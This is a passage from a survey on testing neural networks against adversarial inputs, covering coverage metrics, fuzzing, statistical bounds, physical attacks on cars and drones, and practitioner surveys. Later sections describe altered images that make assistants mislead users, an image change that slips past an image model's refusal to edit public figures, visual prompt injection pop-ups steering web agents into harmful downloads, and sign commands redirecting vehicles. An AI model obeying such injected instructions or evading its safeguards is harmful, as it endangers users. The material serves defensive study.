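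Pei and colleagues' tool, DeepXplore, avoids the need for an oracle by comparing several networks trained for the same task. It starts with an image that they all label the same and changes it by gradient steps, as an attack does. Each step is meant to lower one network's score for the shared label, keep the other networks' scores high, and activate a neuron that no test has activated yet. If the networks then disagree about the label, at least one of them is wrong. The user can restrict the changes to realistic ones, such as brightening every pixel equally or adding black rectangles that imitate dirt on the lens. From 2,000 starting images, DeepXplore found between 1,720 and 1,996 disagreements for each of the ImageNet and driving networks. One driving network correctly steered left on the original image but steered right, towards a guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

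Marijan and Gotlieb point out that comparing networks does not reveal a mistake that all of the networks make. This matters for security because adversarial examples often fool several networks at once.

Pei and colleagues also ran DeepXplore on digits with and without the coverage goal. The distance in the table is the average sum of pixel changes between a generated image and its starting image.

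| Run | Coverage goal | Neuron coverage | Disagreements found | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | 69.4% | 871 | 237.9 |
| 1 | on | 70.6% | 776 | 283.3 |
| 2 | off | 66.7% | 789 | 194.6 |
| 2 | on | 67.8% | 680 | 253.2 |
| 3 | off | 68.9% | 734 | 170.8 |
| 3 | on | 70.2% | 658 | 182.7 |

The coverage goal reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14% in every run. Pei and colleagues reply that this number means little, because many failures can share one cause, and that the greater distance shows more diverse failures. Their first point is fair, but the second is weaker because the distance measures how far each image moved from its starting point, not how much the failures differ from one another.

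### Finer criteria

A few images can activate most neurons at a low threshold, so researchers proposed stricter criteria. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents DNNCov, a tool that measures six criteria, including the first three in this table.

| Criterion | What the tests should reach |
|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | Each of k equal sections of the range of outputs that a neuron produced on the training images |
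| Boundary coverage | Outputs above and below that range |
| Top-k coverage | For each neuron, an image on which it is among the k most active in its layer |
| Surprise coverage | Images whose neuron outputs differ from those of the training images by various amounts |

In 2023 Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), which measures how much neurons' outputs vary and how strongly they vary together, without using thresholds. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) object in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* that NLC isn't a coverage measure, because adding tests can lower it. If two tests give a neuron the outputs 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set tests everything the smaller one did.

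NLC's developers avoid such drops by ignoring any test that would lower the value, but the result depends on the order of the tests. In the example, starting with 5 and −5 gives a final value of 62.5, while starting with 10 and −10 gives 100. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times and found that the lowest value was up to 10.42% below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

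### Fuzzing and metamorphic tests

A coverage-guided fuzzer generates many inputs from a starting pool. It repeatedly picks an input, alters it at random, and adds the result to the pool if it triggers behavior that earlier inputs did not. *TensorFuzz* (2018), a tool by Odena and Goodfellow, applied this method to neural networks. It counts an input as new if the resulting neuron outputs are far enough from all those recorded so far. Another fuzzer, DeepHunter, alters images in ways that should preserve their meaning, such as rotation, blurring and small pixel changes, and uses neuron-coverage criteria to decide which to keep. Marijan and Gotlieb note that fuzzing cannot ensure that the tests reach a particular goal.

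DeepHunter can test an altered image without a label because it checks a metamorphic relation, a rule for how a change in the input should affect the output. For example, rotating an image slightly should not change the predicted class. The ε-robustness that verifiers prove is also a metamorphic relation.

A steering command needs a tolerance, because a car can follow a road safely with slightly different steering angles. Pei, Wang and colleagues, in *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning*, describe the rule used in DeepTest, a tool that adds fog, rain, blur and other changes to road pictures. If θ is the angle that a person chose and θ′ is the network's angle for the altered picture, the test passes when

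(θ − θ′)² ≤ λ·MSE,

where MSE is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered pictures. Suppose that the MSE is 4, so the network is typically wrong by 2°. With λ = 5, the tolerance is √20, or about 4.5°. If the person steers at 10° and the network steers at 15° in fog, the test fails, but with λ = 9 the tolerance is 6° and it passes. The number of faults that DeepTest reports therefore depends on λ. The tolerance also grows with the network's ordinary error. A network that is typically wrong by 4° gets a tolerance of 8.9° at λ = 5, so a worse driver can pass more easily.

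DeepTest simulates fog by laying an image of fog over the road scene. Marijan and Gotlieb report that DeepTest's images were not realistic enough for testing real systems. DeepRoad, a later tool, uses a generative network to produce rain and snow, which raises the same doubt as proofs about generated handwriting.

### Search in driving simulators

A wrong steering angle for one picture may do no harm if the car corrects it at the next, but a series of small errors may take the car off the road. A simulator can test for both because each steering command moves the simulated car and so changes the next picture.

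The tester describes a scene with a few numbers, such as a pedestrian's starting point and speed, the height of the sun and the density of the fog. A search program runs several scenes, records how close the car came to the pedestrian in each, and varies the most dangerous ones. If the closest approaches in three scenes were 4, 2.5 and 0.8 metres, it would vary the 0.8-metre scene next. A collision counts as a failure whatever the correct steering angle was, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct angle for each picture. However, the tester has to exclude scenes in which no driver could have avoided the collision.

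This search is guided by a measure of danger, whereas a coverage-guided search is guided by neuron outputs that may be unrelated to danger. Results from the simulator apply only to the scenes and images it can produce, and a network may respond differently to real camera images. This search will find an attack with a printed sticker only if the tester includes stickers among the things that vary.

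### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested whether coverage correlates with robustness. They trained 25 networks on digits or CIFAR-10 and attacked each with three methods. They then retrained each network three times, once with each method's adversarial examples added, which gave 100 networks in all. For each network, they measured the coverage achieved by the standard test images and calculated a CLEVER score, which estimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

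They compared the two with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two measures rank every pair of networks the same way and −1 if they rank every pair in opposite ways. For neuron coverage and CLEVER, τ was between −0.16 and −0.29. At −0.29, the network with higher coverage is less robust in nearly two thirds of pairs. Adding adversarial examples to the test images raised their coverage, but larger increases in coverage did not go with larger gains in robustness from retraining. The only significant correlation was negative, for top-k coverage on CIFAR-10.

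A tester has one network and wants to know which images to use. The experiment by Dong and colleagues does not quite settle this, because they used the same test images for different networks.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, varied the images instead. They attacked six image classifiers and two steering networks with two gradient attacks. To raise coverage, they added a term to each attack's objective that favors evenly spread neuron outputs. This produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. They calculated the correlation between coverage and the share of successful attacks for each combination of network, attack and threshold, using four thresholds.

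Of the 64 correlations, only two were strong and positive (0.76 and 0.75), while 33 were negative, many of them weakly. Both strong positive correlations came from the same digit classifier and attack, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. At a threshold of 0, the correlation for that classifier and attack was −0.67, so even its sign depended on a threshold that the tester has to choose. In 44 of 64 further comparisons, higher coverage was associated with less natural images.

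The average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% without the extra term to 35% with its largest weight. An attack with a second aim will probably succeed less often, whatever that aim is. The experiment therefore shows that pursuing coverage makes attacks less successful, but it does not show that coverage contains no information about a test set. Harel-Canada and colleagues do not call neuron coverage useless, but they warn against making it the goal of test generation.

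Gradient attacks have done better than coverage-guided search in direct comparisons. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, found that DeepHunter uncovered fewer defects than PGD and improved robustness less. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the comparison on four data sets and nine networks and reached the same conclusion. They also retrained some networks on generated images that had raised coverage and others on generated images that had not, and found no significant difference in the quality of the retrained networks.

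Yang and colleagues found that retraining on images from either DeepHunter or gradient attacks did not repair the failures that the other method had found. This was still true when they limited DeepHunter to differentiable changes, such as small changes to pixel values, so its use of rotation and blur does not explain the difference. The two methods seem to find different faults, which supports keeping the fuzzer, but the experiment does not show that this is due to coverage rather than DeepHunter's random changes.

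*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for the early successes of coverage-guided tools. Adversarial examples occur throughout the regions into which these criteria divide a network's behaviour, so a tool that searches for them will find them with or without high coverage. Few researchers have separated the effect of the coverage guidance from that of the search itself. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 89 papers. Of these, 36 counted the inputs or failures that a test generator produced, and only eight examined what the coverage guidance contributed. The survey found no consensus on how to evaluate coverage criteria.

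Part of the disagreement is about what coverage should measure. NLC's developers assumed that a set of adversarial examples should have higher coverage than ordinary test images. Kim and colleagues disagree, because a set made up only of unusual cases may reveal many faults and still leave most ordinary behaviour untested. They recommend judging coverage criteria by many kinds of fault, including ones that researchers plant. In one experiment, ordinary test images exposed 44 of 101 CIFAR-10 networks with planted faults. The same images exposed 46 after adversarial changes too weak to alter the original network's predictions, although NLC's developers had treated images changed in this way as weak tests. The difference is small, but it shows that their assumption does not always hold.

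*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied language models and found that inputs causing errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than random noise did. Coverage reflected the diversity of a test set in most of the paper's comparisons, so it may help a tester notice that a set lacks variety. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out a limit to this use. If the training images contained no snow, the network may have no neurons that respond to it, and test images without snow could then reach high coverage.

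### Random trials and the rule of three

Statistical testing ignores the inside of the network and estimates how often it fails. If a network fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that n independent random trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three. After 10,000 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.03%. A single failure in the 10,000 raises the bound to about 0.047%. To show that at most one input in a million fails, the tester needs about three million trials without a failure.

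A rate of 0.03% can still be high for a system in constant use. At that rate, a classifier that processes 30 camera pictures per second would fail about once every 111 seconds. The bound holds only if the right answer for each trial is known, the trials are independent, and they come from the same source as the inputs in use. Ten thousand consecutive pictures from one drive are not independent, because neighbouring pictures are nearly identical.

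An attacker breaks the last condition by choosing the inputs, and needs only one that fools the classifier. If only 0.03% of the 5 to the power 3,072 images in the earlier ball around a small colour image fool it, the number of adversarial examples still has 2,144 digits.

Random trials can be badly misleading. Suppose that changing any of the 3,072 values by ε raises or lowers the margin by wε, depending on the direction. An attacker who moves every value in the harmful direction lowers the margin by 3,072wε. If a coin toss decides each direction, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change in the margin is only √3,072 × wε, or about 55wε. If the original margin is 554wε, ten times the typical random change, random changes would close it in fewer than one in 10²¹ trials, so the classifier would almost certainly pass all of 10,000 trials. The attacker could still close the margin using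 just over 18% of the permitted change to each value.

An attacker who can only submit ordinary images can still exploit a small failure rate. At 0.03%, the first failure comes after about 3,300 attempts on average, and the attacker can then resubmit the same image. Randomized smoothing turns random trials into a guarantee against an attacker, but only for the smoothed classifier.

### Rare failures and conformal prediction

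Plain random trials take too long to measure very rare failures. Importance sampling speeds this up by drawing dangerous inputs more often and weighting the results to correct for it. If very dense fog occurs on one drive in 100,000 and the tester simulates it in half of the runs, each failure in that fog counts as 1/50,000 of a failure. The average is correct if the runs include every kind of input that can cause a failure. If the tester has overlooked a cause, the estimate will usually be too low, and the tester won't be able to tell from the results.

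Multilevel splitting divides one rare event into a series of more common ones. The program draws 1,000 random images from the ball and keeps the 100 with the smallest margins. It copies these and moves the copies at random, rejecting any move that raises the margin above the level already reached. It then keeps the tenth with the smallest margins and repeats. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1, so 22 rounds can estimate a probability of 10⁻²², which would take more than 10²² images with plain random sampling.

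The result is an estimate with a margin of error, and it is reliable only if the random moves can reach all the failing images. If a backdoor makes a network fail only when one pixel crosses a precise value, and the network's margins are otherwise high, images with low margins do not lead the search towards the trigger, and the estimate is too low. Even if an estimate of 10⁻²² were correct, the linear classifier above could still be fooled by its attacker.

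Conformal prediction gives an exact probability bound from a limited number of trials. Suppose a program draws 999 random images from the ball and sorts their margins. If it draws one more image the same way, the new margin is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order. The chance that it is below the tenth-smallest of the original 999 is therefore at most 1%. If that tenth-smallest margin is positive, a new random image keeps its label with a probability of at least 99%. This holds for any network, however large, because the argument uses only the order of the margins. The 99% is an average over all the samples the program might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can give a bound that holds less often.

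NNV, which came fifth in the 2025 verification competition, includes a method based on conformal prediction alongside its exact and approximate proofs. NNV's developers write in the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues that this method scales better to large networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees. A "safe" verdict from it is much weaker evidence than a proof. In the linear example, the tenth-smallest margin would be about 77% of the original margin, so the classifier would easily pass the conformal test.

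## Trials on vision systems in use

The tests described so far measure how often a network gives a wrong answer. In a car, a drone or a chatbot, other software processes that answer and may discard it, store it or act on it repeatedly. Researchers who attack a whole product usually can't inspect its network, so they prepare the attack on a public model and then try it on the product. The result depends on whether the attack transfers and on how the rest of the system handles the error.

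### Traffic signs and production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) presents the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. The researchers had no access to the car's software. They printed altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled its sign recogniser in real driving conditions.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether such successes are typical. They used published attacks that hide a real sign or make a false one appear, which earlier researchers had mostly tested on academic models. They tried 30 combinations of attack and target on four production cars, with three runs each, and 28 of the combinations failed. Overall, 6 of the 90 runs succeeded (6.67%), so the other two combinations must have worked every time. The original papers had reported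 an average success rate of 51.6%.

Three of the four cars remember signs they have recognised, which makes hiding a sign harder and faking one easier. Suppose a car takes 20 pictures of a stop sign as it approaches and stores the sign after recognising it once. An attack that hides the sign in 90% of pictures has to work in all 20, which has a 12% chance (0.9^20) if the pictures are independent. An attack that makes a false sign appear in only 10% of pictures needs to work just once, which has an 88% chance. A test of the network alone would rate the first attack nine times as effective, but on the road the second is seven times as likely to succeed. Successive pictures are not independent, and a car may need several detections before it stores a sign, but memory would still give the false sign an advantage.

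A car that checks signs against the speed limit in its map data may reject a false sign, but it may also reject a real temporary limit at roadworks. If the dashboard shows the limit from the map, testers may also think the car resisted an attack that fooled its camera.

The cars in these trials drove at 5 miles per hour. At that speed a car takes ten times as many pictures of a sign as at 50, which gives a hiding attack more chances to fail and a false sign more chances to appear. Three runs are also very few, because an attack that fails three times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 63%, by the calculation behind the rule of three. Wang and colleagues informed the makers but did not name the cars, so outsiders can't check whether a software update has since changed the result.

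### Controllers, rules and other sensors

Components other than memory can also stop an error. A tracker links detections across successive pictures, so it can keep following an object that the detector briefly misses. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that caused a detector to miss its target more than 70% of the time had no effect on the complete driving system.

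In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) traced how far such errors spread through three complete driving programs, TCP, NEAT and Rails, by attacking them in the simulator CARLA. The attacker knew each program's image network but not its other parts, and could place one printed patch in the scene. As far as the researchers know, no real vehicle uses these programs.

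Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three programs. The attack on TCP gave the same result in three trials, but it failed when the researchers did not correct for how the simulator changes the patch's colours.

Patches designed to steer the car off course fooled the networks but did not divert the car. TCP's network planned a left turn, but the car drove on as before. TCP compares the network's planned path with the next GPS target on the route and follows the target if the two differ too much. When the researchers switched this rule off, the car left its lane. NEAT has a similar rule but still turned correctly with the rule switched off, probably because of its controller, the module that converts a planned path into steering commands. Wong and colleagues calculate that TCP's GPS rule alone makes steering attacks impossible at at least 30% of the locations in the simulated town.

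The GPS rule did not help against the stopping attack, probably because a stationary car is not heading in the wrong direction. A second sensor such as LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, might detect that the road ahead is clear. However, Wong and colleagues cite earlier proposals for objects that fool LiDAR, or LiDAR and cameras together. Other safeguards are emergency braking and an attentive driver. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) includes both in simulated attacks on OpenPilot, a widely used driver-assistance program.

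The rest of the system can also make a small error worse. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) applied 72 non-adversarial disturbances, such as rain, glare and sensor noise, to the camera or LiDAR data of a full-size research car. They tested the disturbances first on recorded data and then on a 450-metre urban street without lane markings. Some camera disturbances that caused only small average errors on the recordings made the car leave its lane or collide on the street. Others caused large errors on the recordings but had little visible effect on the car's driving.

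The average error on recordings does not show how brief errors build up as the car drives. With LiDAR, the disturbances reduced the number of detected objects more consistently, but this loss also predicted failures on the road poorly. The experiment used one car, one street and a steering network the researchers had trained themselves, but it is still good evidence that ranking disturbances by their effect on the network can miss the most dangerous ones.

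### Drones that follow a person

A drone that follows a person typically adjusts its distance to keep the person the same size in its picture. If its tracker locks on to a smaller area, the person seems to have moved away, and the drone flies closer. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) caused this error with patterns printed on umbrellas, and the distance controller moved the drone dangerously close.

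The researchers first tested the umbrellas on a drone they had built, using trackers whose networks they knew. From all seven starting distances, two patterns designed to keep working as the drone approaches pulled it to within half a metre. A person carried the drone forward for safety, so these trials only approximate a real flight.

Xie and colleagues then flew each of three commercial drones ten times, without access to the drones' software. They counted a flight as a success if the drone came close enough for a net gun to reach it (within 9 metres), for an attack on its sensors to be possible (within 6 metres), or for it to crash.

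| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already inside | already inside | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already inside | already inside | 80% |

Only one of the printed patterns fooled the commercial drones. Xie and colleagues suspect that the DJI Mini 4 Pro checks its tracking in ways that the two lighter drones do not. They informed both manufacturers before publication and do not mention a reply.

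They also tested VOGUES, a defence that looks for inconsistencies in how a tracked object moves and appears over time. Across four trackers, it raised an alarm in an average of 3.7% of cases without an umbrella, 66.3% with an ordinary umbrella, and 52.4% with a pattern designed to avoid detection. At that setting, a harmless umbrella was more likely to trigger an alarm than the attack, so an operator could not rely on the alarm.

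### Emergency lights and recorded crashes

*PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) starts from 16 recorded crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. These were accidents, not attacks, and investigators identified driver distraction as a primary cause. Feldman and colleagues wanted to know whether flashing lights could also have confused the cars' vision systems.

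Researchers filmed a car with emergency lights using the cameras of seven commercial driver-assistance products, including a Tesla Model 3. In the Tesla footage, three object detectors recognised the car with confidence above 0.9 while the lights were off. Once the lights were flashing, the confidence fluctuated, at times dropping below 0.4. Adding a tracker did not solve the problem. The effect was strongest in the dark, and an attacker could cause it with lights bought online.

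Feldman and colleagues used open-source detectors because they had no access to Tesla's. Their experiment therefore shows that footage from these cameras can confuse common detectors but, as they acknowledge, not that it confused the software in the cars that crashed. The US road-safety agency NHTSA replied that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights. Tesla replied that its bug bounty program, which pays for reports of security flaws, did not cover adversarial changes to the environment.

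### Face recognition and identity checks

Face-recognition systems can be attacked in two ways. In a presentation attack, the attacker puts something in front of the camera, such as a photograph, screen or mask. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds a prepared image or video directly into the software in place of the camera's picture. Defences against one may not help against the other. A program that looks for the texture of paper will find none in an injected file, and checking that a picture came from a real camera does not stop someone wearing a mask.

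Tests of these systems need at least two error rates, the share of attacks accepted and the share of genuine users rejected, because a system could stop every attack by rejecting everybody. An average success rate across kinds of attack can also mislead. If nine kinds of mask never work and a tenth always does, the average is 10%, but an attacker who knows which mask works will always succeed. The number of permitted attempts also matters, because an attack that works 5% of the time has a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

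NIST tests software that detects presentation attacks. Developers submit their programs, and NIST runs them on its own images. This allows a fair comparison, but the tests leave out a product's camera, its limit on attempts and any human reviewer. They also provide little information about injection attacks.

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues ran a related test on AI assistants that recognise faces. They made 90 images by altering photographs of ten public figures so that each person would resemble each of the other nine to a neural network. They then asked four commercially developed models who was in each image.

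| Model | Named the person the attacker chose | Failed to name the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% |

Avoiding recognition was much easier than impersonating a particular person. The comparison excluded GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because they refuse to identify people in pictures, which also blocks the attack. These rates do not apply to identity checks, which compare a new picture with a stored one and use networks trained for that purpose. The attack changes the image file, so against an identity check it would be an injection attack.

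### Assistants that interpret pictures

The same researchers tested whether altered images could make assistants mislead their users. They knew nothing about the commercial networks and prepared the images on public versions of CLIP, a network that represents images and text in a common numerical form. Most changes stayed within an L∞ distance of 8/255.

In one experiment, researchers altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events so that CLIP associated them with the words "fake news". They then asked six models, five times per photograph, whether the event was real. Claude Opus 4.6 called the events fake in 37.5% of its answers, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 47.5%, GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Maverick in 67.5%, Grok 4.2 in 97.5% and Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview in 100%. Because the experiment used only eight photographs, these figures may depend heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

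The ranking of the models also depends on the task. In another test, the researchers altered a picture of an acne drug to resemble a prenatal supplement. The drug can cause birth defects, but Claude Opus 4.6 and four other models called it safe in pregnancy in all five answers. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the correct warning.

Some attacks worked only because a product has several components. Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview refuses to edit pictures of public figures. It rejected every request with the original photographs but accepted 86 of 100 after the researchers altered the photographs to resemble AI-generated faces. In a sample of the results, most pictures still clearly showed the public figure. The part that checks requests probably relies on the network's internal representation, which the attack changes, while the part that generates the picture preserves what is visible. Testing either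 part alone would not reveal this weakness.

The models' other abilities made the attacks harder. When the researchers altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, every model they tested resisted the attack, apparently because it could read the text. Altering the whole screenshot often worked, but not when the user asked what the article said about the person. Pictures of medicine boxes needed changes of up to 32/255, which are easier to see. A long answer can also expose the attack by naming an object that isn't in the picture. Web search was a less reliable safeguard because altered portraits also misled reverse image search from Google and other companies.

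The researchers regard their success rates as lower bounds, since a real attacker could try many versions of an image in private and publish only one that works. They reported the problem to xAI, which operates Grok, on February 3, 2026, and gave it two months before publication, but received no response.

### Web agents and misleading text

An assistant that acts for its user can do more damage than one that only answers questions. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested web agents, which click, type and download files on a user's behalf. Visual prompt injection places misleading instructions where the agent will see them. Here the instructions were ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a request to sign in again, and the screen did not show the harmful destination behind the button. The attack made no hidden changes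 to pixels, so a certificate for a perturbation ball would not cover it.

The benchmark has 360 pages, half for agents that see only the screen and half for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. The agents used an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on local copies of ten websites, so these were not trials of commercial products. Without a defence, the attacker achieved the final goal, such as getting the agent to download a file, in 92.0% of runs with screen-only agents and 89.3% of runs with agents that also received the list.

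Zhang, Zhong and colleagues then tested published defences with 540 runs for each combination of defence and agent. They first used fixed pages, then pages that another AI model had adapted to each defence over up to ten rounds. The table gives the attacker's success rate in percent for three of the defences and the average over all of them.

| Defence | Screen only, fixed | Screen only, adapted | Screen and page elements, fixed | Screen and page elements, adapted |
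|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, which inspects the screen | 24.3 | 78.3 | 15.9 | 80.6 |
| DeAction, which checks each action | 60.9 | 88.3 | 70.4 | 74.1 |
| Examples of safe behaviour in the prompt | 36.9 | 69.8 | 90.9 | 95.2 |
| Average of all defences | 78.2 | 91.9 | 81.4 | 92.0 |

Most of the defences barely helped even against the fixed pages. SnapGuard did best against those pages, but largely because it raised alarms at pages with very simple images, and an attacker could easily change the images. DeAction retained some protection, but on harmless pages it raised an alarm in 43 of 60 runs with agents that receive page elements.

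The researchers also retrained a detector on their attack pages. It then stopped all the fixed attacks, but its false-alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for screen-only agents and 76.7% for the others. It seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. Attacks adapted to the retrained detector might succeed more often than the fixed ones.

Misleading text can affect vehicles too. The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (2026) describes an attack called CHAI, which puts commands on signs to redirect vehicles controlled by models that interpret both images and language. The attack exploits the models' ability to read text, which had protected assistants against altered photographs. It succeeded in 81.8% of simulated driving tests. In a hallway, a miniature robot car followed the command "Proceed Onward" even while reporting that it might hit obstacles.

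### Small samples, changing products and criminal use

The commercial trials with physical objects are small. Six successes in ten flights are compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%, and this range does not account for differences between individual drones, places or software versions. Hosted assistants are easier to test hundreds of times, but their operators can replace the model at any time, and earlier results may then no longer apply.

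A product may resist an attack only because the researchers designed the attack on a network too different from the product's own. Xie and colleagues succeeded with several umbrella patterns on their own drone, whose tracker they knew, but only one of these patterns also worked on the commercial drones. Someone who extracted the network from a commercial drone could probably design a more effective pattern against it.

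Manufacturers could learn more from their own failure records, but they rarely have to share these records with outside researchers. According to Feldman and colleagues, neither the car industry nor NHTSA has published the technical causes of the Tesla crashes. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often similar errors occur without a crash, or whether a later update has fixed them.

None of the successful attacks in these trials was a crime against a real victim. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues write that attacks like theirs might start to appear outside the laboratory. They also mention that people used Grok to generate millions of sexual deepfakes in late 2025. Those users simply asked for the images, which fits Gilmer and colleagues' argument that attackers choose the easiest method available.

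These studies record no criminal use of adversarial examples, but that is only weak evidence that criminals don't use them. A victim may see nothing wrong with an altered picture, and an investigator without the maker's records may be unable to tell an attack from an ordinary error.

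## What practitioners report doing and what rules ask them to show

Makers of commercial vision systems rarely publish their security tests, so most evidence about ordinary practice comes from surveys and interviews with people who build machine-learning models. Few respondents had tested a model against deliberately altered inputs. Almost all the answers date from 2023 or earlier, so practice may have changed since.

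### How many organisations test

For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed the developer in charge of the models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in fields where security matters, such as banking, health care and government. All 28 said that the security of their AI systems was important to their business. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, three said that they secured their machine-learning systems, and the other 22 said that they did not and lacked the tools to do so. Securing a system does not necessarily involve attacking it, so fewer than three may have attacked their own models.

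*Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 21 data scientists and engineers, averaging 80 minutes each. Only one had tested a model against attacks before release, and none monitored models in use for attacks. The others measured accuracy on ordinary data, checked the security of the surrounding software, or did no security tests. A few tried to break their models by hand, using odd formats, very large numbers or complicated sentences. Such tests can catch careless errors, but they would not find adversarial examples for an image classifier.

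Three out of 25 is 12%, and one out of 21 is about 5%. Even if both samples were random, the true shares could be as high as 31% and 24%. Neither sample was random, because Siva Kumar and colleagues left out startups, and Mink and colleagues recruited through Upwork, a website for freelancers. Only two of the 21 interviewees listed images among their data. These figures are therefore weak evidence about carmakers or face-recognition companies, which have more reason to test than most.

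A third set of interviews, reported in *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), had more favourable results. A measure against attacks on models came up in eight of 15 interviews, and nine interviewees believed they had techniques in place that worked as defences. But these measures were often ordinary parts of preparing data and training a model, which the interviewees did not connect with security. Such steps may still help against an attacker, but only testing would show whether they do.

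### Free testing toolkits

The software for such tests is free. Besides CleverHans, the library that Goodfellow and Papernot promoted in 2017, engineers can use Foolbox, SecML or the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which IBM first released in 2018. An engineer connects a trained model to ART, chooses an attack such as PGD, and sets the distance metric and the limit ε. ART returns altered images, and the engineer measures the model's accuracy on them. ART also includes attacks on training data and some certification methods, such as randomized smoothing. New libraries still appear, such as SecML-Torch (2025), which *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) cites.

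Siva Kumar and colleagues compare these libraries to dynamic analysis, in which a tool runs a program to look for faults. They hope developers will add the attacks to the automatic checks that run each time somebody changes the software. A model that had become easier to fool would then fail the checks before it reached customers.

None of the surveys counts how many firms use ART or its rivals. When Mink and colleagues asked people how they would defend a model, many said they would look for a ready-made tool, but nobody knew of or had used one. Several wanted defences built into the libraries and cloud services they already used. A network's resistance depends mainly on how its developer trains it, and ordinary training in TensorFlow or PyTorch provides very little. Yet many of the security analysts who spoke to Siva Kumar and colleagues expected the algorithms in these libraries to resist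 manipulation already, because they assumed that the large companies publishing them had tested them. Ten of the 28 organisations bought machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to take care of robustness.

A toolkit makes an attack easy to run, but the engineer still has to choose an attack that suits the model. Many defences published by specialists passed their developers' own tests and then failed against a better attack. Only five of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of the subject.

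### Why most do not test

Nearly half of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed did not know that attackers could target a model. Their degrees, online courses and company training seldom covered such attacks. Those who did know had mostly learned from podcasts, blogs or research papers, and several found the papers hard to follow or apply. One interviewee estimated that one practitioner in ten can read them.

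Most of these companies also had nobody responsible for the task. Data scientists thought the security team would handle attacks, but one interviewee had never worked with the security team and described it as living in a different world. The people who collected the data often did not know how others would use it, and those who trained the models did not know how it had been checked.

Interviewees also objected that projects were short and that hiring the necessary specialists was expensive. One put the price at millions of dollars a year, and another, who built financial models, said that a bank would not accept any loss of accuracy. Even the best adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 do lose several percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images, which is a reason against defending a model. Testing a model, however, leaves its accuracy unchanged, and AI agents have written attacks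 on research defences for a few dollars each.

Some practitioners did not test because they misjudged what access an attacker would need. One interviewee, whose company offered its models to clients through an online interface, thought an adversarial example would require breaking into the company's internal systems. But anyone who can submit an input can submit an altered one.

Other practitioners had considered the threat and thought it irrelevant. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), asking them to explain how relevant each kind of attack was to their work. Those who dismissed adversarial examples said that an attacker could not get at the inputs (11 replies), that the attack made no sense for their application (ten), or that they doubted anyone would bother (seven). When Siva Kumar and colleagues asked organisations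 which attack would hurt most, ten chose poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data. Two chose adversarial examples, and none chose adversarial examples in the physical world, which the researchers suggest was because the organisations had no cars or drones.

### What outsiders can reach

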